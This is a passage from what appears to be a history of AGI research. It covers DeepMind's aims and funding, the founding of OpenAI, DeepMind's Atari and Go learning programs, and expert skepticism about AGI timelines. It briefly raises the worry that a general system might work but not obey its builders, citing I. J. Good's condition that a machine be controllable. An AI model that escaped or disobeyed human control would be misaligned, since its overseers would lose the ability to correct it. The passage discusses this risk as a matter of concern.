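The plan had critics from the start. Brooks and Hassabis took opposite sides in a set of short essays that Nature printed in 2012. Brooks, the robot builder, thought neuroscientists and AI engineers were reasoning in a circle, since the neuroscientists described the brain as a computer and the engineers then hoped to make computers intelligent by copying the brain. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge physiologist, objected that a single synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, and called it naive to represent one with a line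 of code. Bray was discussing how to reproduce a human brain, though. For people who only wanted more intelligent machines, he recommended copper and silicon, so on that point he was closer to Hassabis than his objection suggests.

Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, raised the more awkward objection that an algorithm suited to a slow brain with little data may be a poor choice for a fast machine with a lot of it. Signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than in a modern processor, and the brain learns from far fewer examples than a computer can store. Mobileye's pedestrian detector, for example, had needed millions of pictures. Shashua still expected AI to advance "in leaps and bounds" if people understood how the brain performs cognitive tasks, but his objection leaves Hassabis without a rule for telling which of the brain's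 methods are worth copying.

The tools were also cruder than the plan required. Hassabis put some of his hope in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in a working brain. Its signal averages over many thousands of neurons and lags behind their activity by seconds, so fMRI is much better at showing where something happens than at revealing the algorithm the brain uses.

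### Why memory, and why games

Hassabis said he most wanted to find a good algorithm for learning abstract knowledge from images, such as what a city is or how heavy something looks. Programs could already process images, but he saw no good algorithm for this next step. His doctoral work approached the problem through memory, focusing on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. In his best-known paper, people with amnesia also had trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests that the brain builds remembered and imagined scenes using some of the same mechanisms.

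That would be useful to copy, because an agent that can assemble a scene it has never encountered can try out a plan before acting on it. The finding is also weak evidence that a few mechanisms might each serve several abilities, which would support the hope for a compact recipe for intelligence. However, Hodson reports that in 2018 Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate.

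In the 2010 talk Hassabis also cited studies suggesting that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. Replay could help a machine too, as the corridor described earlier shows. There the agent needed many walks to learn the squares' values. If it stores every step of the first walk and repeatedly applies the same correction to the stored steps, the values spread back without any more walking. If it replays the steps in reverse order, one pass is enough, because each square's value is corrected using a neighbour's value that has already been updated.

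DeepMind's Atari program later used a form of replay. This kind of replay lets a program learn more from the same experience, but it doesn't turn a picture of streets and buildings into the idea of a city. Hassabis was still working on that in 2015, when he said DeepMind's next steps were abstract concepts and a long-term memory that mimicked the hippocampus, according to IBTimes UK.

Games were the obvious place to test such ideas. A game has clear boundaries, a program can play it much faster than real time, and the score supplies the reward that reinforcement learning requires. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground" for algorithms. He also knew games well. At 13 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and he later programmed *Theme Park*, a simulation that sold 15 million copies. A collection of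 games also helps test generality because other people designed them, with no thought of making them easy for a particular program. The main drawback is that problems outside games rarely come with a score.

### One solver for every problem

Hassabis also needed a reason to build AGI before working on disease or energy directly. He has described AGI as potentially a "meta-solution" to any problem, and according to Hodson he told the Observer that he expected it to master cancer, climate change, genomics and macroeconomics, among other things. In the Financial Times' *The mind in the machine* (2017), he wrote that such problems had become so complex that even the world's top scientists struggled with the details. If so, each field needs more intelligence than it has, and supplying it one field at a time would be wasteful.

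In 1965 the codebreaker I. J. Good made a related but bolder claim, calling the first ultra-intelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Impett's *Prometheus Wired*). Good expected such a machine to keep upgrading itself. Hassabis's argument doesn't require that, because a general solver could be used many times even if it never improved.

A simple sum shows what the argument does require. Suppose there are N problems, and a narrow system for each costs c. A general solver costs G to build and then a to apply to each problem. Building the general solver first is cheaper when

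G < N(c − a)

If c is 10, a is 1 and G is 900, it pays off once there are more than 100 problems. But the attempt may fail, and then all the narrow systems still have to be built. If the chance of success is p, the condition becomes

G < pN(c − a)

If the same solver has a one in ten chance of success, it would have to solve more than 1,000 problems to be worth building. A believer can answer that science has many thousands of problems, so even a small chance of success could look worthwhile to Hassabis.

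The saving depends on a being much smaller than c, which requires generality to be something like a single capacity. If it is instead a large bundle of separate skills, most new problems will call for a new skill, and applying the "general" solver will take almost as much work as starting again. The evidence available in 2010 was thin. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, covers every computable environment with one rule, but nobody can run it. A human brain can both do physics and write novels, but that doesn't prove that one mechanism is responsible for both. Hassabis later said that in any finite system "there always has to be some degree of specialization". The argument can still hold if he is right, because the solver doesn't have to be the best at everything, so long as it makes later problems much easier to solve.

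The calculation also fails if G is enormous. Hassabis and his co-authors called human-level AI a daunting task in 2017, so they weren't assuming it would be easy. Their best reply is that c may be enormous too. If working out how a cell behaves takes more intelligence than people have, no amount of narrow work by human teams will solve that problem. This is plausible for some problems and wrong for others. For example, DeepMind's own AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system.

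According to Hassabis, problems can already be solved this way if they have a huge number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding meets all three conditions, but macroeconomic policy lacks a clear quantity to optimise because people disagree about what the economy is for. Hodson makes a similar point about climate, where a measure that is good for the atmosphere may conflict with an oil company's share price. A more intelligent machine might find better compromises, but it could not calculate whose interests should come first. So *a* stays high for political problems, however good the solver is.

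The remaining assumption is that narrow problems can wait. The calculation counts money but not time, and someone who falls ill in 2015 gains nothing from a general solver that arrives in 2030. The argument would therefore be weak if it called for moving all of science onto AGI. But in 2010 DeepMind was a handful of people in the attic of a terraced house near UCL, and almost everyone else was still working on narrow problems, so very little had to wait. More has to wait as AGI projects take more of the world's researchers and money. DeepMind also didn't strictly follow its own plan to solve intelligence first, since it started work on both protein folding and hospital software in 2016.

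Good had also said that his machine would be the last invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition the two-step plan leaves out. A failed attempt at a narrow system wastes the money spent on it. The sum does not account for a general system that works but does not obey, which could do far more damage than G, as Legg feared.

### Finding the money

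The plan would have fit poorly in a university, because academic grants mostly pay small groups for a few years of well-defined work, and talking about thinking machines had done little for anyone's career. According to Hodson, Hassabis wanted to combine the drive of a start-up, the talent of the best universities and the money of a rich company. He had already run a games studio, Elixir, which spent years on a political simulation that proved too ambitious to program as planned. He closed the studio in 2005. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, believed Hassabis had founded Elixir mainly to learn how to manage people.

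DeepMind's open ambition confused most investors but attracted Peter Thiel, a billionaire who funded the Singularity Summit. In 2009, Thiel had said his greatest fear was that the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the summit, largely to have a minute with him. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. According to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, Thiel liked the company partly because its aim was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had stopped investing, on the grounds that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds the second reason bizarre for 2012.

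The aim also helped with hiring, though it is hard to say how much. Hassabis recruited many researchers from Europe, which got less attention from Silicon Valley companies, and by 2015 DeepMind had more than 100 researchers with doctorates working on what he called an Apollo programme. Current and former staff told Hodson that the research agenda was among the company's greatest strengths, and that many felt more loyal to Hassabis and the mission than to Google. But DeepMind also paid very well and offered freedom from academic pressures. No comparable laboratory offered the same money and freedom without the mission, so nobody can separate the mission's effect from theirs. The early recruits are the best evidence that the mission itself attracted people, because they joined before DeepMind had Google's money.

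Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, while IBTimes UK gives it as £300 million, or about $500 million at the time. Hassabis told Fortune that he had turned down a higher offer from Facebook, now Meta. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also made an offer. Hassabis disliked raising money and chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

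DeepMind kept its London base and operated as a separate entity. Hodson also reports, citing a person familiar with the deal, that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement put any core AGI technology DeepMind might create under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would have worked. In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. That division did not work on core AGI technology, but the move shows how quickly Google could act where no such contract applied.

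Google's purchase of DeepMind showed that an organisation could fund the pursuit of general intelligence, at least for a while. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, a rate at which the first £2 million would have lasted less than three days. It spent £200 million on staff alone. Its income included £54 million billed to other companies in the Google group, so the research depended on an owner willing to absorb the losses.

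### A second project

Hassabis had hoped there would be only one project. According to Mallaby, he imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded centre to build safe superintelligence, as physicists had gathered in New Mexico to build the atomic bomb. A team with no competitors could stop to check its work. But Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed people who did not want it to have that team.

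On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers, under some sort of non-profit that would hold the technology for the world. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a further plan from that year, which Musk agreed to, for a small elite team to build the first AGI, with Altman and Musk among five people in charge.

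Altman's reasoning is weaker than it looks. If AGI is coming anyway, it does matter who builds it, but his reasoning leaves out that a new competitor may also change when AGI arrives and how carefully people build it. Altman could have replied that Google would soon have faced competition even without OpenAI, as Facebook's offer for DeepMind had already shown. The disagreement is over how many serious competitors there would otherwise have been, which is hard to know.

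OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. The backers included Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Thiel, who had also helped to start DeepMind. Altman expected DeepMind to make large counteroffers to everyone he had recruited, and he asked Musk about raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Talented people evidently wanted to work on AGI, and within five years of DeepMind's founding, hiring them had become expensive.

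Hassabis saw the new company as a betrayal. Musk and Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard its plans. According to Mallaby, they then used what they had learned "to double-cross him". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* notes that Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, which helps explain why the book conveys his anger so well. In a February 2016 email reported by The Decoder, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Another email, from the trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, endorses the fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Hassabis thought a single project was the safest way to build AGI because one group would control the result, and his rivals thought it dangerous for the same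 reason.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to Gubrud's 1997 idea of machines that replace workers than to Hassabis's standard, which is every cognitive ability of the human mind. A system that did most office work but never had an original scientific idea might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Hassabis's. A company can more easily compare its products with paid jobs than with the whole mind. But OpenAI did not specify whether the work includes physical jobs such as plumbing, or which year's economy counts. The year matters because work that machines do cheaply may stop being worth much, while people move to jobs the machines cannot do.

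In the Charter, OpenAI also worried that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would have restored something like Hassabis's single project when it mattered most.

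The promise was unusual and, in one respect, admirably specific. But OpenAI would have had to judge a rival's progress from outside, and the rival might have reasons to hide or exaggerate it. OpenAI would also have had to decide that the rival shared its values, and people at OpenAI had already described the leading candidate as a possible dictator. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. That argument is reasonable for a laboratory that wants influence, but every competitor can use it, and each one that does speeds up the race.

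Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, pointing out that hostile states have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. The reviewer also notes that Musk and Altman seem to have started competing for reasons unrelated to China. The 2015 emails support the reviewer's point about motives, since the rival discussed in them is Google. They are less useful for judging whether anyone could have prevented a race. DeepMind had shown that investors would pay for AGI research and that a large company would pay far more, and it could not keep this secret.

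Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's approach again in *Our principles* but left out the promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. He expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he now argued for putting general AI in as many hands as possible, and wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone."

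## 2013 to 2020: What learning to play Atari and Go showed

DeepMind first tested its plan on the Atari 2600, a home games console released in 1977. In each game, the player sees a picture, moves a joystick and gets a score. If a program could learn many of these games without anyone explaining the rules, that would be some evidence that one way of learning can serve many purposes.

Researchers had reasons to doubt that a neural network could learn to play Atari games. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, using a small network to estimate the value of each position. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and draughts went less well. Many people concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice keep leading players to new positions. Other work showed that reinforcement learning with a neural network could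 diverge, meaning that its estimates never settle. Most researchers therefore turned to simpler functions, whose estimates settled more reliably.

### From the screen to the joystick

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) went back to neural networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knows Q can pick the action with the highest value without predicting what each action will do to the screen.

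The console draws a picture of 210 by 160 pixels 60 times a second. DQN turned each picture grey, shrank it to 84 by 84 and stacked the last four, because a single frame of *Pong* does not show which way the ball is moving. The stack went through two layers of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to a pattern wherever it appears. A further layer of 256 units combined the results. The final layer had one output for each joystick action the game allowed, which was the estimated Q of that action. Games allowed between 4 and 18 actions.

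At first the program acted at random. Over the first million frames it gradually shifted to taking the action with the highest output nine times in ten, and it kept exploring at random the rest of the time. After each action it had a reward r and a new state s′, which gave it a target for the value it had just relied on:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest value the network gives to any action a′ in the new state. Suppose the game is *Breakout*, in which a bat bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The network values moving the bat left at 4.5. The program makes that move, and a brick breaks, for a reward of 1. The network's highest output for the new screen is 5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the old estimate was too low by 1.45. Backpropagation then changes the weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. The other actions get no correction,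 because the program did not try them.

This update would change only one entry in a table of values, but a network uses the same weights for every screen, so the update also changes its estimates for screens that look similar. This let DQN handle far more screens than a table could list, but it also makes training unstable. Consecutive screens look almost the same, so raising the value of one tends to raise the value of the next. If the 5 in the example drifts up to 5.5, the target rises to 6.445, so updating the network also moves the target it is being trained to match.

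DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN dealt with this by adding a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the max Q term. Its weights stay fixed for thousands of updates at a time, so the target stays at 5.95 while the main network's estimate approaches it. The program then copies the main network's weights into the target network.

Both versions used experience replay, which also helped keep training stable. An agent that keeps moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen, and a network trained on those frames in order would adapt to that side and get worse at the other. DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32, so each batch mixed experience from many moments. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching replay off caused a severe drop in performance.

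Some games award points in ones and others in thousands. To use the same settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues also counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. They acknowledged that the program therefore could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

In 2013, DeepMind tested its learning program, DQN, on seven Atari games. DQN beat all earlier learning programs on six of them and a human expert on three. DeepMind published the results in December, a month before Google bought the company.

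### Forty-nine games and forty-nine networks

The fuller test, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, came out in Nature in February 2015. It covered 49 games, with one architecture, one learning algorithm and one set of settings for all of them. DeepMind compared the program with a professional games tester on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100:

100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

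If random play earns 10 points in a game, the tester earns 110 and the program earns 85, the program's score is 75 per cent. DQN reached at least that level in 29 of the 49 games, and it beat the best earlier learning programs in 43. "Human-level" was therefore a fair description of its play in most of the games, but not all.

The best-known failure was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN did about as well as random play. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull to reach a key, and earns no points until then. Suppose this took only 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A random player would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until it succeeds, every reward is 0 and every target is close to 0, so the network has nothing to learn from. This is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion again, and learning cannot avoid it, because the program has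 to find a reward by chance before it can learn.

*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) reported much better results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and another hard game, *Private Eye*, when the program started from points that human players had reached. This suggests that finding the rewards was a large part of the problem. The technique also added some human knowledge to a method whose main attraction was that it needed none.

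DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, starting from random weights, so nothing learned from *Breakout* carried over to *Pong*, even though both involve hitting a ball with a bat. DQN was a general algorithm, since the same method worked for many tasks, but it did not produce a general agent. That distinction matters less under Goertzel and Wang's 2007 definition, which depends on what a system can learn. But a person who learns a second game can still play the first, and what they learned from the first usually helps somewhat with the second.

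Even so, DQN had answered the doubts left by TD-Gammon. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book looking back on the experiments, calls learning to choose actions directly from pixels a major achievement. Earlier programs had mostly needed people to decide which features of the screen mattered, while DQN learned them from the score.

### Go, with human games and without

Go was a harder test than the Atari games, which mostly reward quick reactions. Go rewards looking ahead, and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves in a game that lasts about 150 moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a program that uses two kinds of neural network to reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can ignore most moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the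 program can stop looking ahead long before the end of the game.

People supplied much of the knowledge at this stage. The researchers first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with the previous best of 44 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the network, which played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Finally, they trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved network played against itself.

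AlphaGo, the resulting program, combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search plays out many imagined lines from the current position. At each step it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers, its average result so far and a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. A promising move that the search has not tried gets a large bonus, which falls to a quarter of its size after three visits. After that, whether the search keeps choosing the move depends mainly on its results. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick game played out from there, and uses the average to update its estimate of every move that led to the position. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

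AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Experts had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

The program still benefited from human games. Inside the search, the network that imitated people performed better than the one improved by self-play, presumably because people consider a varied set of good moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. This left open whether the program could have reached the same level without human games.

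*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. A single network produced both the move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. In each position, a search used the network to look ahead and usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The researchers then trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made later searches stronger, which in turn gave it better moves to learn from.

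After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The researchers rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

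| Program | Learned from human games? | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The human games turned out to be unnecessary rather than very harmful, though people often say that human knowledge was holding the machine back. AlphaGo Master used human games and hand-made features with essentially the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, and it was already rated 1,119 points above the program that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero was rated another 327 points higher, so most of the improvement came from better engineering.

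That result matters more to the dispute about general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero got the knowledge that guided its search entirely from the rules and its own games, contrary to what Lighthill had assumed. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer some that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about the "ladder", a simple chase that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

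After training, AlphaGo Zero still needed search to play at its best. When its network chose moves without looking ahead, its rating fell to 3,055, a little below that of the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

### Removing the game, then the rules

AlphaGo Zero still used some facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so the researchers could turn each position into eight examples. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forwards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed this technique and nearly all the tuning for particular games. They ran the resulting program, AlphaZero, on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own.

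AlphaZero beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, by 28 wins to none in 100 games, with 72 draws. It also beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, by 90 wins to 8, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network directed the search much more selectively. AlphaZero had learned, without handwritten rules for doing so, something like the ability to notice which moves deserve attention, which Dreyfus had found missing from the chess programs of 1965.

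AlphaZero made headlines by passing Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. The full chess run took nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours for the games alone, which would keep a single chip busy for about five years. AlphaZero played 44 million games during the run, as many as a person playing ten games a day would play in about 12,000 years.

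AlphaZero also relied on perfect knowledge of the rules, because its search used them to work out the position each imagined move would lead to. This is a serious restriction outside board games, since nobody can give a program an exact simulator of a kitchen or a company. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a model that the program learned.

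Their program, MuZero, had three parts. The first turned the recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second took a hidden state and an imagined action, and produced the next hidden state and the expected reward. The third took a hidden state and predicted good moves and the final result. Together, they let MuZero search through imagined futures without consulting the rules. The hidden state only had to lead to correct predictions of rewards, moves and results. It didn't have to resemble the real board, so it could leave out details that made no difference to play.

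MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. It also learned the standard set of 57 Atari games. Its median score there was 2,041 per cent of the human level, after 20 billion frames and 12 hours of training per game. So one algorithm could now handle both quick reactions and deep planning. More search kept improving its play at Go, but in Atari the benefit stopped at around 100 simulated lines of play per move, probably because its learned model of those games was less accurate.

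MuZero still relied on the program that ran the game to supply the legal moves in the current position and the score or the winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues left adding chance events to the model for later work, and did not directly address games such as poker, where players hide information from each other.

### The last few Atari games

An average score can hide complete failures. MuZero scored 27,469 per cent of the human level on *Beam Rider*, which alone adds about 480 percentage points to its average over 57 games, but it did no better than random play on *Venture*. It beat the human benchmark on 51 games and fell short on the other six. For anyone interested in generality, those six matter more than an even higher score on *Beam Rider*.

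Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built Agent57 to play the Atari games that other programs kept failing. Some of these games are hard because the first reward may come only after hundreds of actions, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agent57 therefore received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. This bonus shrank quickly for screens it had already seen in the current game, and slowly for those it had seen often during training.

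*Skiing* is hard for another reason. The player steers downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time, but the reward comes only at the finish. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its size, so it barely affects the agent's choices. With γ at 0.9999, it counts for 90 per cent. An older program with the higher setting beat the human score on *Skiing* but became unstable across the other games. This was a practical example of the problem that had led Legg and Hutter to drop the discount from their definition of intelligence.

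Agent57 learned 32 policies at once, each giving different weights to future rewards and novelty. Before every game, a simple controller chose a policy based on recent scores, and occasionally tried another at random. On *Skiing*, it soon settled on policies that gave heavy weight to distant rewards. In several other games, it first chose policies that explored and later chose ones that collected points.

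This made Agent57 the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games using the same settings for each. Badia and colleagues noted that the benchmark may understate what people can do, and that the best programs were still far from perfect scores in some games. The benchmark for *Skiing*, at least, was demanding, since even a perfect run would score only about 108 per cent.

### Experience and transfer

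Agent57 passed the human level on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. MuZero's 20 billion frames come to more than ten years. DQN trained for about 38 days per game in the 2015 *Nature* study, whose human tester had practised each game for about two hours. The comparison is a little unfair because the tester already knew about ladders, keys and falling, but cognitive scientists later made that prior knowledge central to their case against this kind of AI.

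The programs did come to need less play. A version of MuZero that kept relearning from its old games reached a median of 731 per cent with 200 million frames, about as much play as DQN had used. Later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) described a program called MEME, which scored 364,492 on *Asteroids* after 1 billion frames, compared with Agent57's 105,058 after 90 billion. On *Alien* it got only a third of Agent57's score. Part of the need for so much experience therefore came from the design of particular programs rather than from reinforcement learning itself, though 200 million frames is still more than a month of play.

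Vast experience is easy to collect only in a simulator, where many copies of a game can run at once and nothing breaks when the player loses. A single robot learning at normal speed would need over ten years to collect as much experience as MuZero used for one Atari game. These games also came with a score or a winner. The results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman skill without human examples where a fast simulator and a clear reward exist, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

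None of these experiments tested whether learning one game helped with another. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, each from random weights, and the network for one game could not have been used for another unchanged. The chess network had 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving a piece on an 8 by 8 board. The shogi network needed 11,259 to cover a larger board and moves that return captured pieces to play, which the chess network had no outputs for. A strong chess player who takes up shogi already knows what a fork is and why the king needs protecting, but AlphaZero had to learn both again from scratch.

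These programs met about half of the milestone Legg set in 2011. By 2020, Agent57 had learned fifty-seven games from the screen, which is a fairly wide range. But Legg had also asked for a machine that could carry its understanding from one game to the next, and none of these programs had yet shown that it could.

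## 2015 to 2021: The objection that general intelligence was too far off to aim at

Many AI researchers admired DeepMind's Atari and Go programs but still thought it was too early to aim at AGI. Some thought AGI was centuries away, while others thought that DeepMind's methods lacked essential parts or that people were reading too much into a few narrow successes. François Chollet, then at Google, thought the field was measuring skill when it should have measured intelligence. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, later argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. By 2026, some of these objections had held up much better than others.

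### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about fears that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng said he didn't work on evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He said either problem might become serious in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. He used the comparison for years, and in a talk covered by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all.

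Ng was talking about safety research, but his reasoning also counts against DeepMind's plan, since no company can staff a project that will take centuries. His evidence was that English-to-Chinese translation systems had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the world and still translated much worse than people who had read far less. Ng inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

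The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is centuries away. A missing idea might take five years to find or five hundred, and Ng gave no reason for expecting the longer time. The comparison with Mars is also a little unfair. Nobody can study Martian cities until some exist, whereas AI researchers in 2015 already had learning programs and could run experiments to find their flaws.

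Ng was partly right about the ideas. Modern language models use a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, although developers still train them with backpropagation. He was badly wrong about the time. Eleven years after the interview, AI systems translate well, do programming jobs that take people a day, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. People now argue about whether AGI has arrived, and even those who say it hasn't rarely say it is centuries away.

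### A poll of 80 experts

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wanted data on what experts believed. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American AI association, AAAI, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The single question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied.

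| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5 per cent of the answers. He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked his respondents whether AI was a threat. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he was worried. Bostrom had asked the most-cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell suggested that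 Etzioni's poll could equally well have carried the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also noted that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should be based on data, and that he had provided some.

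His data hardly bear on whether DeepMind was wise to aim at AGI, because the poll was about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar. A Fellow who expected AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as one who expected neither before 2500. Fellows also had no way to express uncertainty, though someone who gives a project a one in ten chance of succeeding within 20 years may think it well worth funding. Experts were deeply divided. According to Slate Star Codex, several experts in another survey thought strong AI was practically certain by 2035, while others gave it a 20 per cent chance or less by 2100.

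None of the Fellows chose the ten-year option, and they were right, since nothing had met Bostrom's definition by March 2026. Nobody can check the most popular answer until 2041.

Etzioni's other yardsticks have given quicker results. His institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Inverse reports that 8,000 teams entered and none got above 60 per cent. In 2019, Aristo, a program from the same institute, scored over 90 per cent on the exam's multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises his later list of warning signs that AGI was getting close. The signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that could pass limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle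 it. Language models can now pass such tests. Self-driving taxis operate in several American cities, but people still help them remotely.

### What a child brings to a new game

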